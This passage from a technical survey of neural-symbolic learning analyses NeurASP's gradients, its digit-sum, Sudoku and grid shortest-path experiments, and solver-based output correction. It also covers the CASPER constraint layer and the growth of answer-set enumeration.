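After the softmax, the slopes from Proposition 1 are exactly twice the ordinary ones for any program. Let $g_j$ be the ordinary slope for value $j$, and let $S$ be the sum of these slopes over all values of the output. Proposition 1 gives $g_j - (S - g_j) = 2g_j - S$. Since $S$ is the same for every value and the probabilities must add up to 1, subtracting it has no effect after the softmax, which leaves $2g_j$. The subtracted term in Proposition 1 therefore changes the length of the step but not its direction.

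A programmer can undo the doubling by halving the learning rate, which sets the step size. The doubling needs more care when training also uses another loss, such as cross-entropy on some labelled images, because the rules then have twice the weight the programmer intended.

*Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2023), which describes an extension of NeurASP called SLASH, reuses the formula and derives its limit. As the network becomes certain, the slope for the right value tends to +1 and the slopes for all the others tend to −1. These slopes don't approach zero, but the softmax step multiplies them by factors that do, so the weights still settle.

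Each ordinary score slope in the table is the probability of a digit given the sum, minus the network's own probability for that digit. For image A, the slope is 87.5% − 70% = 0.175 for digit 1, 12.5% − 20% = −0.075 for digit 0, and 0 − 10% = −0.1 for digit 2. Each training step therefore moves the network's probabilities towards the probabilities given the sum. If one could add these slopes directly to the scores of both images, the probability of a sum of 1 would rise from 0.48 to 0.56, or to 0.64 with the doubled slopes.

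The network's current probabilities therefore also determine the direction of the step. If image A really shows a 0 and image B a 1, the example above still pushes A towards 1, because the network already gives that reading a higher probability and the sum is the same either way. Other examples have to correct the error. Rader and Russo observe that a network can lower its loss on an example by fitting any of the answer sets, including wrong ones, and they link this to the large differences they saw between repeated training runs on harder tasks.

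### Digits learned from sums alone

In the first of three experiments that Yang and colleagues published in 2020, a network had to learn to read MNIST digits without being given their labels. Each training example was a pair of images and the sum of the two digits shown. The task, data and network structure came from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), who had used them to introduce DeepProbLog.

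The network can learn from sums even though most of them don't determine the two digits. A sum of 0 or 18 does, but ten different pairs add up to 9. An untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 learns nothing from a sum of 9, because all ten digits remain equally probable for each image and every score slope is zero. A sum of 1 gives it a push of +0.4 towards each of 0 and 1, and −0.1 for each of the other eight digits. The network therefore learns mostly from the extreme sums at first. Once it can tell a 0 from the rest, a sum of 9 with a 0 in it identifies the other digit as a 9.

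The sums also rule out a consistent misreading. Two images of the same digit $a$ must add up to $2a$, so a network that reads all images of a digit alike can match every sum only by reading $a$ as $a$. Other rules are less strict, so a network can learn the wrong concepts and still give the right answers.

Yang and colleagues compared NeurASP with DeepProbLog and a plain network. The plain network had more parameters than the digit reader, took both images side by side as input, and chose one of the 19 possible sums. NeurASP and DeepProbLog learned much faster than the plain network and had almost the same accuracy as each other after the same number of steps. DeepProbLog took much longer than NeurASP to run each epoch of 30,000 steps because it repeatedly built circuits.

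Rader and Russo later ran the original NeurASP code on this task. Three epochs took 10 minutes and 6 seconds on their machine and were enough to pass 90% accuracy. A network trained with their own faster implementation classified 98% of digits and 97% of sums correctly, averaged over five runs.

The comparison suggests that supplying the addition rule helps. The plain network had to learn both to recognise the digits and to add them from examples, while the other two systems were given the addition rule. DeepProbLog matched NeurASP step for step, which is consistent with the mathematics, because each total choice has one answer set here and both systems therefore maximise the same quantity. The task does not require defaults, aggregates or any other feature specific to answer set programming.

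### Sudoku from text

In the second experiment, the network received a Sudoku puzzle as text, a 9 by 9 table of digits with 0 for an empty cell, and had to output the completed board. The network came from a 2018 project by Kyubyong Park, who had trained it on a million puzzles and reached 70% accuracy. He reached that accuracy by filling in only the cell with the network's most confident prediction, running the network again on the updated board, and repeating until the board was full.

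NeurASP was too slow to train on a million puzzles, so Yang and colleagues used 63,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They trained one copy of the network by Park's method and another through a NeurASP program with the rules of Sudoku, each for 63 epochs. Neither copy used a solver at test time.

| | Park's method | NeurASP |
|---|---|---|
| Cells correct | 89.3% | 96.9% |
| Whole boards correct | 29.1% | 66.5% |

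These figures are the highest accuracy each copy reached on the test boards, so they slightly overstate both copies' accuracy. But with 1,000 test boards, a gap of 37 percentage points is far too large to be explained by which boards happened to be chosen.

It is harder to tell whether the rules caused the gap. Yang and colleagues do not specify what the observation contained. If it held either the given digits or the full solution, the solver would return a single answer set, because a proper Sudoku puzzle has exactly one solution. The probability of that answer set is the product of 81 probabilities, one for the correct digit in each cell, and the logarithm of the product is minus the cross-entropy on the solution. The rules would then add no information that the 63,000 solutions lacked, because training through the rules would move the weights in the same direction as training on the solutions,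 with steps twice as long.

In that case the gain must have come from something else that differed between the two copies, perhaps the step size, the number of puzzles per update, or the weight given to the given cells. The paper lacks a comparison with ordinary training on the solutions that keeps all of NeurASP's other settings. Perhaps the actual set-up was different and the rules did contribute, but the paper doesn't include enough detail to check, because the appendix section for more on the Sudoku experiments contains only a placeholder.

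The trained network is also worse at solving Sudoku than the program it learned from. Given the text of a puzzle, the solver alone finds the correct solution every time. Yang mentions one reason to train such a network anyway, in connection with the shortest-path task. The network can imitate an answer set program and take less time per problem.

### Shortest paths on a grid

In the third experiment, the network had to find the shortest path between two nodes of a 4 by 4 grid. Xu and colleagues made the 1,600 examples by removing 8 of the grid's 24 edges at random and picking two nodes. Of these examples, 960 were for training, 320 for tuning and 320 for testing. The network takes 40 bits as input, 16 to mark the two end nodes and 24 to mark the removed edges, and outputs a probability for each of the 24 edges.

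Yang and colleagues wrote four rules. The first requires a simple path, one that doesn't branch or stop short, by requiring each node to have either 0 or 2 chosen edges. As printed, this rule would reject every path because the two end nodes have only one edge each, so the full program presumably attaches an extra edge to each end. The second rule requires all the chosen nodes to be reachable from one another, which excludes a separate loop elsewhere on the grid. The program defines reachability recursively. A node is reachable from another if a chosen edge joins the two, or joins the first to a node that is already reachable from the second. A constraint then eliminates every answer set in which one chosen node is not reachable from another.

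The third is the weak constraint that favours fewer edges. The fourth bans removed edges:

```
:- sp(X,g,true), removed(X).
```

They trained the same network in four ways. One copy learned from the labelled paths by cross-entropy, without rules. For the other three they dropped the cross-entropy and maximised the probability of the answer sets permitted by some or all of the rules. After 500 epochs they tested the networks without a solver:

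| Test predictions that | Labels, no rules | Simple path | Simple path, reachability, fewest edges | All four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| form a simple path | 28.3% | 96.6% | 100% | 30.1% |
| satisfy reachability | 88.5% | 100% | 100% | 87.3% |
| use no removed edge | 32.9% | 36.3% | 45.7% | 70.5% |
| form a simple path and satisfy reachability | 28.3% | 96.6% | 100% | 30.1% |
| satisfy all four rules | 23.0% | 33.2% | 45.7% | 24.2% |
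| match the labelled path | 22.4% | 28.9% | 40.1% | 22.7% |

When the network trained with three rules, every prediction was a well-formed path between the two nodes, but only 40.1% matched the label. Matching the label is a slightly harsh standard because some graphs have several shortest paths and the data record only one. Counting any shortest path as correct gives 45.7%. The remaining 54.3% of predictions obey every rule the network trained with, but they are useless as routes because they include edges that aren't in the graph.

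This network may have got its right answers by ignoring the removed edges and always drawing a shortest path on the complete grid. In the middle rows, exactly 45.7% of its predictions avoided the removed edges and exactly 45.7% satisfied all four rules, so every path that avoided the removed edges was also a shortest path. That strategy would produce this pattern and about this level of accuracy. For two random nodes, a given shortest path on the complete grid avoids all eight randomly removed edges about 37% of the time, and more often when pairs disconnected by the removal are excluded, as they must be in this dataset.

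This is also what the network was trained to do. Without the fourth rule, the program contains nothing about removed edges, so the answer sets with the fewest edges are the shortest paths on the complete grid. Yang and colleagues conclude from the first three columns that more structured knowledge produces a better-trained network. That is true for these columns by their measure, but the network may have reached 40.1% without learning to account for removed edges, which make the problem difficult. A direct test would be to keep the two end nodes fixed, change the removed edges, and see whether the predicted path changes.

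### Why the fourth rule lowered accuracy

Adding the ban on removed edges completed the definition of the task, but accuracy fell from 40.1% to 22.7%. Yang and colleagues explain that the rule is hard to generalise because the removed edges are random and change between examples. Yang concludes more broadly that more constraints do not always train a network better, and lists a systematic study of their effects as future work.

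The explanation is only partly convincing. The network has the information it needs to learn the rule, since 24 of its 40 input bits show which edges are missing. Taken alone, the rule is also very simple, because the output for an edge should be off whenever the input bit for that edge is on. The network did get better at following it, with the share of predictions without removed edges rising from 45.7% to 70.5%. But the share that formed a path at all fell from 100% to 30.1%.

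The difficulty seems to lie in combining the end nodes with the removed edges. On the complete grid, the answer depends only on the two end nodes. There are 120 such pairs, so each appears eight times on average in 960 training examples, and the network can more or less memorise a path for it. When 8 of the 24 edges are removed, there are 735,471 possible sets of removed edges for each pair, and the network has to work out detours that were not in its training examples. In this sense Yang and colleagues are right that the examples vary too much for the network to generalise from.

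The first and last columns of the table support this reading. Together, the four rules define the shortest path in the given graph. Where that path is unique, the solver's only answer set is the labelled path, so training through the rules amounts to training on the label, as with Sudoku. The two networks performed almost identically, at 22.4% and 22.7%, a difference of one test example. They also formed simple paths at nearly the same rate. However, the network trained with rules avoided removed edges far more often, 70.5% of the time against 32.9%, which the argument doesn't explain.

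On this view, the fourth rule did no damage. It replaced an easier problem, whose answers were sometimes right by luck, with the real problem, which this small network couldn't learn from 960 examples by either method.

On the same data, Xu and colleagues kept the labels and added a semantic loss, with a weight of 0.5, for the rule that the edges must form a simple path between the two nodes. The share of fully correct paths rose from 5.6% to 28.5%, and the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%. The share of correct individual edges fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. Cross-entropy scores each edge separately, so a network can do well on it even when its edges don't join up.

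Yang and colleagues compare their simple-path network with this result and find a similar accuracy (28.9% against 28.5%) with many more valid paths (96.6% against 69.9%). The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because their plain network matched 22.4% of the labels, while Xu and colleagues reported 5.6% for what was supposedly the same model on the same data. The training must have differed somehow, which could also explain part of the gap in valid paths. The simple-path rule improved accuracy by about 23 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' paper but by 6.5 in Yang and colleagues' paper. Neither paper reports training with labels and all four rules together.

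### After the solver is gone

In these path experiments, training with rules made most violations rarer than training on labels alone did, although with all four rules slightly fewer predictions satisfied reachability (87.3% against 88.5%). Training with rules did not guarantee that a network would follow them on a new input. The simple-path network still produced about 11 malformed paths in 320. Even the network with a perfect score could have a failure rate of almost 1%, which is statistically compatible with 320 successes in 320 attempts. The test graphs also came from the same generator as the training graphs, so the score doesn't show how the network would perform on a grid with, say, 12 edges missing.

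The Sudoku network completed about a third of its test boards incorrectly. Assuming that each puzzle has only one solution, every incorrect board either repeats a digit where the rules forbid it or changes a digit given in the puzzle. The program used in training would have detected all of these errors without the correct solution. Paths that crossed removed edges can be detected in the same way, because the input lists the removed edges. However, the addition rule can't detect the digit reader's mistakes after training, because a new pair of images comes without its sum and any two digits have some sum.

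## Correcting outputs with a solver or a constraint layer

A solver can detect an error in a Sudoku board from the rules alone, but to correct the error it also needs the network's other options and their probabilities. A newer approach builds the correction into the network as a final layer whose output always satisfies the constraints.

### The most probable answer set

A solver can find the most probable answer set with the weak constraints from the first Sudoku example, where each possible value costs $-100 \ln p$, rounded. When each total choice has at most one answer set, the lowest total cost marks the largest product of probabilities:

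$$\arg\max_I \prod_{(c=v) \in I} P(c=v) \;=\; \arg\min_I \sum_{(c=v) \in I} -\ln P(c=v)$$

Both sides range over the answer sets $I$ of the program. The rounding rarely matters. If two readings of a board differ in five cells, the comparison involves ten rounded costs, each off by at most half a unit, so rounding can reverse their order only if their probabilities are within about 5% of each other.

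For example, two cells, A and B, must have different values. The network gives A a probability of 0.55 for 1 and 0.45 for 2, and gives B 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 2.

| Reading of A and B | Probability | Cost | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.495 | 71 | no |
| 2 and 1 | 0.405 | 91 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 0.055 | 290 | yes |
| 2 and 2 | 0.045 | 310 | no |

The network's best guess is 1 for both cells, which the rule forbids. The solver changes A to 2 and leaves B as 1 because the network was less sure of A. If the board really shows 1 in A and 2 in B, the network's original reading had one mistake, in B, and the corrected reading has two.

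The correction still reduces errors on average if the probabilities can be trusted. Given that the two cells differ, the reading of 2 and 1 has a probability of 0.405 / 0.46, or 88%. The raw reading always has exactly one wrong cell in this example. The corrected reading has none 88% of the time and two 12% of the time, an average of 0.24 wrong cells. The method works well when the network's mistakes have low confidence, but badly when they have high confidence, because a confident mistake in one cell makes the solver change a correct reading in another.

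If the rules are true of what the image shows, the solver leaves the network's top guess unchanged whenever that guess is completely correct. The guess already obeys the rules, and no permitted reading is more probable. Correction therefore can't lower the share of boards read without a mistake, although it can lower the share of correct cells by changing correct cells on misread boards.

### Sudoku boards from images

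Yang and colleagues tested this kind of correction on images of Sudoku boards. Their network only reads the board, and the program solves it. A single rule, in slightly shortened form, gives every cell that the network reads as empty a digit from 1 to 9:

```
{a(P/9,P\9,N): N=1..9} = 1 :- identify(P,img,empty).
```

`P` numbers the cells from 0 to 80. Dividing it by 9 gives the row, and the remainder gives the column. Without this rule, the program only checks that the digits already on the board don't repeat in a row, column or box. With it, the program also requires that the board have a solution. The table shows the share of test boards read without a single mistake:

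| Training boards | Network alone | No repeated digits | A solution must also exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| 17 | 31% | 62% | 80% |
| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 21 | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| 23 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Requiring the board to have a solution helps because a misread digit may not clash with any other digit but still leave an empty cell with no possible digit. With 15 training boards, the full program repaired about two thirds of the boards that the network misread, and with 21 it repaired 87%. A better network probably makes fewer mistakes per misread board and more often ranks the correct digit second.

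Neither check can detect a digit that the network reads as an empty cell, because removing a digit never eliminates a solution. Removing one can add solutions, though, and a proper puzzle has only one, so a programmer could have the solver search for a second and treat finding it as a sign of a missing digit.

The share of boards solved correctly equals the share read correctly in every row of the table. Yang and colleagues compare their 15 to 25 training boards with the 216,000 examples an earlier graph neural network needed to reach 96.6% on Sudoku given as text. This difference reflects the division of labour more than it reflects learning, because the solver handles the rules of Sudoku and their network only has to tell nine computer-generated digits and a blank apart. Even 25 boards contain 2,025 labelled cells, which is a fair number for that task.

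The division of labour also makes it easy to change the rules. In anti-knight Sudoku, a number may not appear twice a chess knight's move apart. The same network can read the board, and the program needs one more line:

```
:- a(R1,C1,N), a(R2,C2,N), |R1-R2|+|C1-C2| = 3.
```

A knight moves two squares in one direction and one in the other, so the row and column distances between its start and end cells add up to three. The condition also covers two cells that are three apart in the same row or column, but the ordinary rules already forbid a repeat there. Sudoku-X, which bans repeats on the two diagonals, needs two more constraints. Offset Sudoku bans repeats at the same position within different boxes and uses coloured images, so the network needs three input channels instead of one and must be retrained. It needed 70 training boards to read the images perfectly. A network that had learned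 to solve Sudoku, such as the one trained through rules on text puzzles, would have to learn each variant again.

### Labels for toy cars

The toy-car program takes the network's labels as given. The object detector supplies the pixel coordinates of a box around each object, and the program compares the boxes. In one of Yang and colleagues' pictures, the box around a child is 350 by 350 pixels, and its lower edge is 350 pixels from the top. Another box is 200 by 100 pixels, and its lower edge is 400 pixels from the top.

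Suppose the network labels the second box a car. The box's lower edge is closer to the bottom of the picture than the child's, so the program infers that the car is closer to the camera. But the car's box covers 20,000 pixels and the child's covers 122,500, so the exception to the default about sizes applies, and the program derives that the car is a toy.

The conclusion depends on Yang and colleagues' assumption that the camera is at the same height as the objects, since otherwise a lower edge doesn't mean a nearer object. The rules would also label a real car in the foreground a toy if the edge of the picture cut off so much of it that its box was smaller than that of a person behind it. The example covers two pictures, so it shows what the rules can express but gives no error rate.

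The program could change a label only if it had the network's probabilities. In another example from Yang and colleagues, the network can't tell whether a round object attached to a car is a wheel or a doughnut. "Wheel" is the commonsense answer, but the solver couldn't choose it if it received only the fixed label "doughnut".

### What fixed readings lose

Entering the network's best guesses as facts discards both the alternatives and the network's confidence. A programmer could restore the alternatives by letting the solver change any reading for a penalty of one unit, but without the probabilities, which show that A is the weaker reading in the two-cell example, changing A and changing B would carry the same penalty.

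Wrong facts can also be consistent with the rules, in which case the solver completes the wrong puzzle without any warning. Eiter, Inoue and Moriyama (2026), in *Neural Decision–Propagation for Answer Set Programming*, measured how quickly such errors accumulate. They used 4 by 4 Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits and weakened the digit reader by training it on fewer labelled images. One method entered every digit the reader found as a fact and ran an ASP solver. Another trained a neural network to complete the board from the same readings. The third was NDProp, their own trainable solver, which used the readings only as a guide. The table gives the share of boards completed correctly, averaged over three runs:

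| Labelled images used | Digits read correctly | ASP with fixed facts | Neural network | NDProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.25% | 92.77% | 84.07% | 95.33% |
| 50% | 99.24% | 92.40% | 84.17% | 93.80% |
| 10% | 99.12% | 90.03% | 83.23% | 92.43% |
| 5% | 98.58% | 85.60% | 80.87% | 88.07% |
| 1% | 96.89% | 70.47% | 73.30% | 74.30% |

Digit accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, and the ASP method's accuracy fell by 22. If errors are independent, multiplying the accuracies of the individual cells gives a drop of roughly this size. The ASP results in all five rows are consistent with between 10 and 12 cells having to be right. A board has 16 cells, but some mistakes do no harm. For example, a digit read as a blank is not entered as a fact, and the solver can often fill it in from the rest.

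With the weakest reader, even the plain neural network did better than the ASP solver, although nothing forces the network's boards to obey the rules. The network can learn to complete boards despite bad readings, whereas the solver treats every reading it receives as fact.

Eiter and colleagues did not test an ASP solver that received the reader's probabilities as weights, which would be the fairest comparison. The test therefore doesn't show that NDProp handles uncertain readings better than an ASP solver. Some of NDProp's advantage of 1.4 to 3.8 points may come from its freedom to depart from the readings.

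### Constraint layers

An external solver works on the network's finished output, while a constraint layer corrects the output as part of the network's computation. The layer can stay in place during both training and use, and gradients can pass through it. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes several earlier layers and presents a new one.

A semantic probabilistic layer compiles the rules into a circuit. For each input, it multiplies the network's distribution by this circuit, which removes every forbidden combination. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, a step that NeurASP leaves out. For the two cells, this would give 88% to the reading (2, 1), 12% to (1, 2), and 0% to the repeats.

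CCN+ is a constraint layer that moves individual outputs into a range consistent with the other outputs. If every dog is an animal and the network gives 0.8 to "dog" but 0.6 to "animal", the layer can raise "animal" to 0.8. Any cut-off that accepts "dog" then also accepts "animal". Konathala and colleagues ran CCN+ in one of their tests using PiShield, software that compiles logical clauses into a layer.

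Both kinds of layer scale poorly to large problems. The circuit of a semantic probabilistic layer can become very large, and the layer has to rescale the distribution for every input. CCN+ represents an output with ten values as ten separate yes-or-no outputs, which multiplies the number of rules.

### CASPER's projection

CASPER, from Imperial College London, keeps each output as a list of probabilities and changes the list only if its largest entry is a forbidden value. In principle it looks for the nearest list, by squared distance, whose largest entry is an allowed value. Let $\hat y_j$ be the network's probability for value $j$, let $t$ be the allowed value with the highest probability, and let $A$ be the set of other values with a probability of at least $\hat y_t - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny margin. The layer sets

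$$z_t = \frac{\hat y_t + \sum_{j \in A} \hat y_j + |A|\,\epsilon}{1 + |A|}, \qquad z_j = z_t - \epsilon \ \text{ for } j \in A$$

and leaves the remaining values alone. In words, it pools the probability of the best allowed value with the probabilities of all the values that beat it, shares the total out equally, and gives the allowed value a slight edge. Konathala and colleagues give an example with three colours at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, where only the first is allowed. With a margin of 0.01, the output is 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2.

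This formula is a shortcut, because finding the nearest list exactly would require sorting the probabilities, which is slow on a graphics processor. The shortcut can change more entries than necessary. If the allowed value has a probability of 0.1 and the others have 0.7 and 0.2, the nearest list is about 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but the shortcut gives about a third to each. Konathala and colleagues prove that both methods select the same value. The corrected numbers shouldn't be treated as the network's confidence, since a value that started at 0.1 can end up in first place.

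The projection also blocks part of the gradient during training, because pooling erases the differences between the pooled values. To restore it, Konathala and colleagues add a penalty on the squared distance between the lists before and after correction. The penalty pushes the network towards outputs that need little correction.

### Compiling the rules in a fixed order

When there are several outputs, CASPER processes them one at a time in an order the programmer chooses. At each step it finds the values that the earlier choices still allow, and applies the projection if the network's highest-scoring value isn't among them. CASPER compiles the rules in advance, working backwards from the last output, so that an early choice never leaves a later output without an allowed value.

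Take the two cells again, with A before B, and suppose that B can't be 2 because its column already contains a 2. The rules include these two clauses:

- B is 1.
- A is 2, or B is 2.

The clauses require different values of B, so both can hold only if A is 2. Compilation adds "A is 2" to the rules for the first step. Without this added clause, A would keep its highest-scoring value, 1, and no value of B would satisfy both original clauses.

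Compilation guarantees that the procedure never gets stuck, but not that it finds the best answer. In the original example, without the extra 2 in B's column, either value of A leaves a value for B. CASPER therefore keeps A at 1 and then has to set B to 2. This output has a probability of 0.055, compared with 0.405 for the solver's answer. If CASPER set B first, it would return A = 2 and B = 1. Konathala and colleagues prove that CASPER always gives each output in turn the most probable value still allowed. Starting with the outputs the network predicts most confidently would help, but these differ from input to input, and compilation depends on one fixed order.

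Compilation time grows exponentially with the conflict width, which is the largest number of earlier outputs that any output is linked to, either by the original rules or by the clauses that compilation adds. On a Sudoku board, every cell is directly linked to 20 others, and compiling the rules for the whole board is infeasible.

### Warcraft paths and handwritten Sudoku

In their main test, Konathala and colleagues used maps made from the terrain of the computer game Warcraft II. Each type of terrain has a weight for crossing it, from 0.8 for grass to 9.2 for water. A network takes an image of the map as input and has to output the path with the lowest total weight from the top left corner to the bottom right. They used 10,000 training maps and 1,000 test maps for each of two grid sizes.

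The natural rules for a path link so many cells that compilation would be intractable on a large grid. Konathala and colleagues replaced the path with a walk, which lists the cell visited at each step. Each cell must be a neighbour of the one before, and the walk stays at the goal after reaching it. These rules link each step only to the next, so the conflict width is 1. A walk may visit a cell twice, so a final step removes the loops. For example, on a 3 by 3 grid with cells numbered 0 to 8, the walk 0, 1, 4, 3, 0, 3, 6, 7, 8 becomes the path 0, 3, 6, 7, 8.

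| | 12 × 12: valid | 12 × 12: cheapest | 30 × 30: valid | 30 × 30: cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CASPER in training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| CASPER added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER in training and use | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |

The semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example on both grids. Almost all of CASPER's benefit comes from having it in place when the network is used. Training with CASPER and then removing it left the network about as likely to produce broken paths as before. Similarly, the networks trained on NeurASP's path rules still crossed removed edges. The third row is the most useful for someone with an existing network, because adding CASPER required no retraining.

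On the large grid, every path is valid, but only 12.1% have the lowest possible cost, and 40.5% come within 10% of it. The main problem seems to be perception, since better searching doesn't help when the network ranks two neighbouring routes in the wrong order. In a variant where the network made a separate prediction for every step, about 7% of the paths had the lowest cost. An exact search through the same probabilities, limited to moves right and down, reached 6.3%.

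Konathala and colleagues exclude from their comparison systems in which the network estimates the cost of each square and a shortest-path algorithm finds the route. They call this a strong alternative, but their task requires the network to predict the path itself. Such systems divide the work in the same way as NeurASP's image Sudoku, and every path they produce is valid by construction. They would be the first thing to try for someone who only wants good routes.

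They also say CASPER needs no problem-specific engineering beyond stating the constraints. In this test, much of the engineering went into stating them. They had to turn paths into walks, and for each step they removed the cells that no walk could occupy then. For the large grid, removing those cells cut compilation time from 32.1 hours to 16 minutes.

The Sudoku experiment used 10,000 boards of handwritten digits, 500 of them for testing. One network reads the digits, a second completes the board, and CASPER corrects the completed board. A third network then blanks out cells that look unreliable, and a Prolog program fills them in. Because the rules for the whole board can't be compiled, CASPER applies the ban on repeats separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. A change that makes a row valid can put a repeat in a column, so CASPER doesn't guarantee that the whole board is valid.

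After CASPER's correction, 66.0% of the boards were correct, against 25.2% for the best competing method, which uses the rules only approximately and only during training. After the Prolog program ran, the figures were 84.7% and 81.0%, so a solver at the end removed most of the difference. With a fine-tuned language model in place of the second network, the final figures were 81.8% and 80.0%. The published comparison doesn't include a run of the same system without CASPER, so CASPER's contribution is hard to isolate.

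### Defaults, recursion and preferences

CASPER accepts clauses about outputs that take values from finite lists, which gives it the expressive power of propositional logic. Konathala and colleagues say that it does not cover soft constraints, so it has no counterpart to ASP's weak constraints. It does not cover continuous quantities either.

A constraint layer also loses default negation, though this is less obvious. In the program about Dilbert, a man counts as single unless the program derives that he is a husband. Written as a clause, this rule becomes "Dilbert is not a man, or is a husband, or is single." A layer can satisfy the clause by making him a husband even if nothing suggests a marriage, whereas an answer set can't contain such an unsupported fact. The toy-car rules would have the same problem, because a layer could satisfy the default about sizes by making an exception that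 the boxes don't support.

A programmer can add clauses that require facts to have support, such as a clause that allows Dilbert to be a husband only if he is married. This works for programs without recursion. With recursion, facts can support one another in a circle, and excluding every possible circle can take an exponential number of clauses unless the programmer introduces extra variables. For example, the Warcraft walk on the 30 by 30 grid has up to 900 steps, each with its own variable and list of possible cells, whereas NeurASP's path program defines reachability in two recursive lines.

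Aggregates such as "at most two neighbours" can also be written as clauses, though this sometimes takes a great many of them. Using clauses instead of ASP matters least for problems like Sudoku, where the rules are plain prohibitions, and most for rules with exceptions, which are a large part of the reason for choosing ASP.

### What a valid output guarantees

A solver with hard constraints and a layer such as CASPER both ensure that the symbols they return obey the rules in the program. CASPER's proof holds for every input, every network and every order of the outputs, provided the rules don't contradict one another. The proof doesn't show that the symbols describe the world correctly.

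Outputs can satisfy a constraint and still be wrong. In one arithmetic test, a network had to classify 256 handwritten digits and predict their sum. Without CASPER, the predicted digits added up to the predicted sum in 0.7% of cases. With CASPER they always did, but the predicted sum was correct in only 10.3% of cases. With so many digits, the network is very likely to misclassify at least one, and the layer can make the sum agree with the wrong digits.

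The rules may also not hold for the input. Suppose a teacher uses the Sudoku program to mark completed puzzles, and a pupil has written two 5s in one row. The network reads both correctly, but the program rejects this reading for breaking the rules and returns a valid board that the pupil didn't write. The guarantee that a solver never makes a correct reading wrong fails here because the rules describe correctly completed boards, and the pupil's board isn't one.

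Konathala and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. A constraint layer can ensure that a system never recommends two drugs with a known contraindication. But it enforces a wrong rule just as reliably, and because every output looks valid, the remaining mistakes may go unnoticed.

An impossible raw output is a useful warning that something went wrong, but automatic correction hides it. A programmer can preserve the warning by recording the size of each correction. For the two cells, the network's most probable reading has a penalty of 71 and the corrected one has a penalty of 91, which is a small change. If only 1 and 2 were permitted, the corrected reading would have a penalty of 290 and be nine times less probable than the original.

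### When no output satisfies the rules

If the program lists every alternative, an unusual input can't by itself leave the solver without an answer, because the probabilities affect how the solver ranks the choices but don't remove any. The program has no answer set only when its rules conflict with one another or with its facts. Entering the network's guesses as facts makes such conflicts common, and dropping improbable values to save time can also cause them.

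The methods fail differently when the rules contradict each other. An ASP solver reports that the program is unsatisfiable and returns no answer set. CASPER's compiler returns a warning before the layer processes any input. A semantic probabilistic layer would have to divide by a total probability of zero.

Weak constraints let a solver return something anyway. Add a third cell, C, to the same row, with a probability of 0.6 for 1 and 0.4 for 2, and suppose the program lists no other digits. Three cells can't all differ if there are only two digits. The programmer can replace the ban on repeats with a cost:

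```
:~ cell(X,N), cell(Y,N), X<Y. [1@1, X, Y]
```

The labels `X` and `Y` make the solver count each repeated pair separately. The solver first minimises the number of repeated pairs, at priority level 1, and then looks for the most probable reading, at level 0. At least one repeated pair is unavoidable, and the most probable reading with only one is 2, 1, 1, at 0.243. The raw reading, 1, 1, 1, is more probable at 0.297 but has three repeated pairs.

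If the penalty is at level 0 instead, the solver weighs repeats against probability. A penalty of less than 10 per pair would leave the raw reading in place, and a larger one would change it. On the scale used here, a penalty of 500 has the same effect as dividing the probability of a reading with one repeated pair by about 150.

A weak constraint gives up the guarantee, though. The solver returns its least bad answer, and a program that ignores the cost will use it like any other. This may be acceptable for a blurred Sudoku board but not for a list of drugs. For rules that must hold, the program can include a way to decline:

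```
{refer}.
:- cell(a,N), cell(b,N), not refer.
:~ refer. [150@0, refer]
```

The atom `refer` means that a person should check the case, and the ban on repeats applies only when `refer` is false. For the original two cells, the solver corrects the reading, because the correction has a penalty of 91, while keeping the raw reading and referring it has a penalty of 71 + 150 = 221. If a similar rule bans a 2 in cell A, the only permitted reading has a penalty of 290, so the solver refers the case. If another bans a 2 in cell B as well, no reading is permitted without referral, but the solver still returns an answer set, which contains `refer`.

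## The cost of enumerating answer sets

To train a network, the original NeurASP has the solver list every answer set that fits each observation, whereas correcting an output requires only the most probable answer set. In *A Simple Extension of Answer Set Programs to Embrace Neural Networks*, a short summary of the system, Yang, Ishay and Lee call the implementation a prototype and attribute its poor scaling to this naive listing. Later papers reported that NeurASP ran out of time on harder tasks.

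Two groups addressed this problem in 2026. Rader and Russo kept the lists of answer sets but reorganised the computation around them, while Eiter and colleagues replaced the solver with a trainable one that makes no list. Earlier systems had reduced the computation in other ways.

### How the lists grow

If a program has $n$ outputs with $v$ values each, and every total choice has one answer set, there are $v^n$ answer sets. Only some of these fit the label of a given training example. With $L$ different labels, an average of $v^n / L$ answer sets fit each label. For the sum of two digits, this is 100 / 19, or about 5.

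Rader and Russo designed a harder test with photographs of playing cards. Each of the 52 cards has its own value from 2 to 53, and the label is the total value of the cards shown. The average number of answer sets per label is 27 for two cards, 950 for three and 40,130 for four. An extra card multiplies the number of combinations by 52 but adds only 51 possible totals, so nearly all of the growth is in the number of answer sets per label.

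These averages understate the work because they count each label once. Totals in the middle of the range have the most answer sets and also come up most often. If all cards are equally likely, the average four-card example has about 67,000 answer sets.

Another of their tasks, Member, has a yes-or-no label. The network sees several handwritten digits, and the label states only whether a given digit is among them. Five images have 100,000 combinations, of which 40,951 contain the given digit and 59,049 don't. With three images the lists average 500 entries. (The paper puts this figure at 30,000, but three digits have only 1,000 combinations.)

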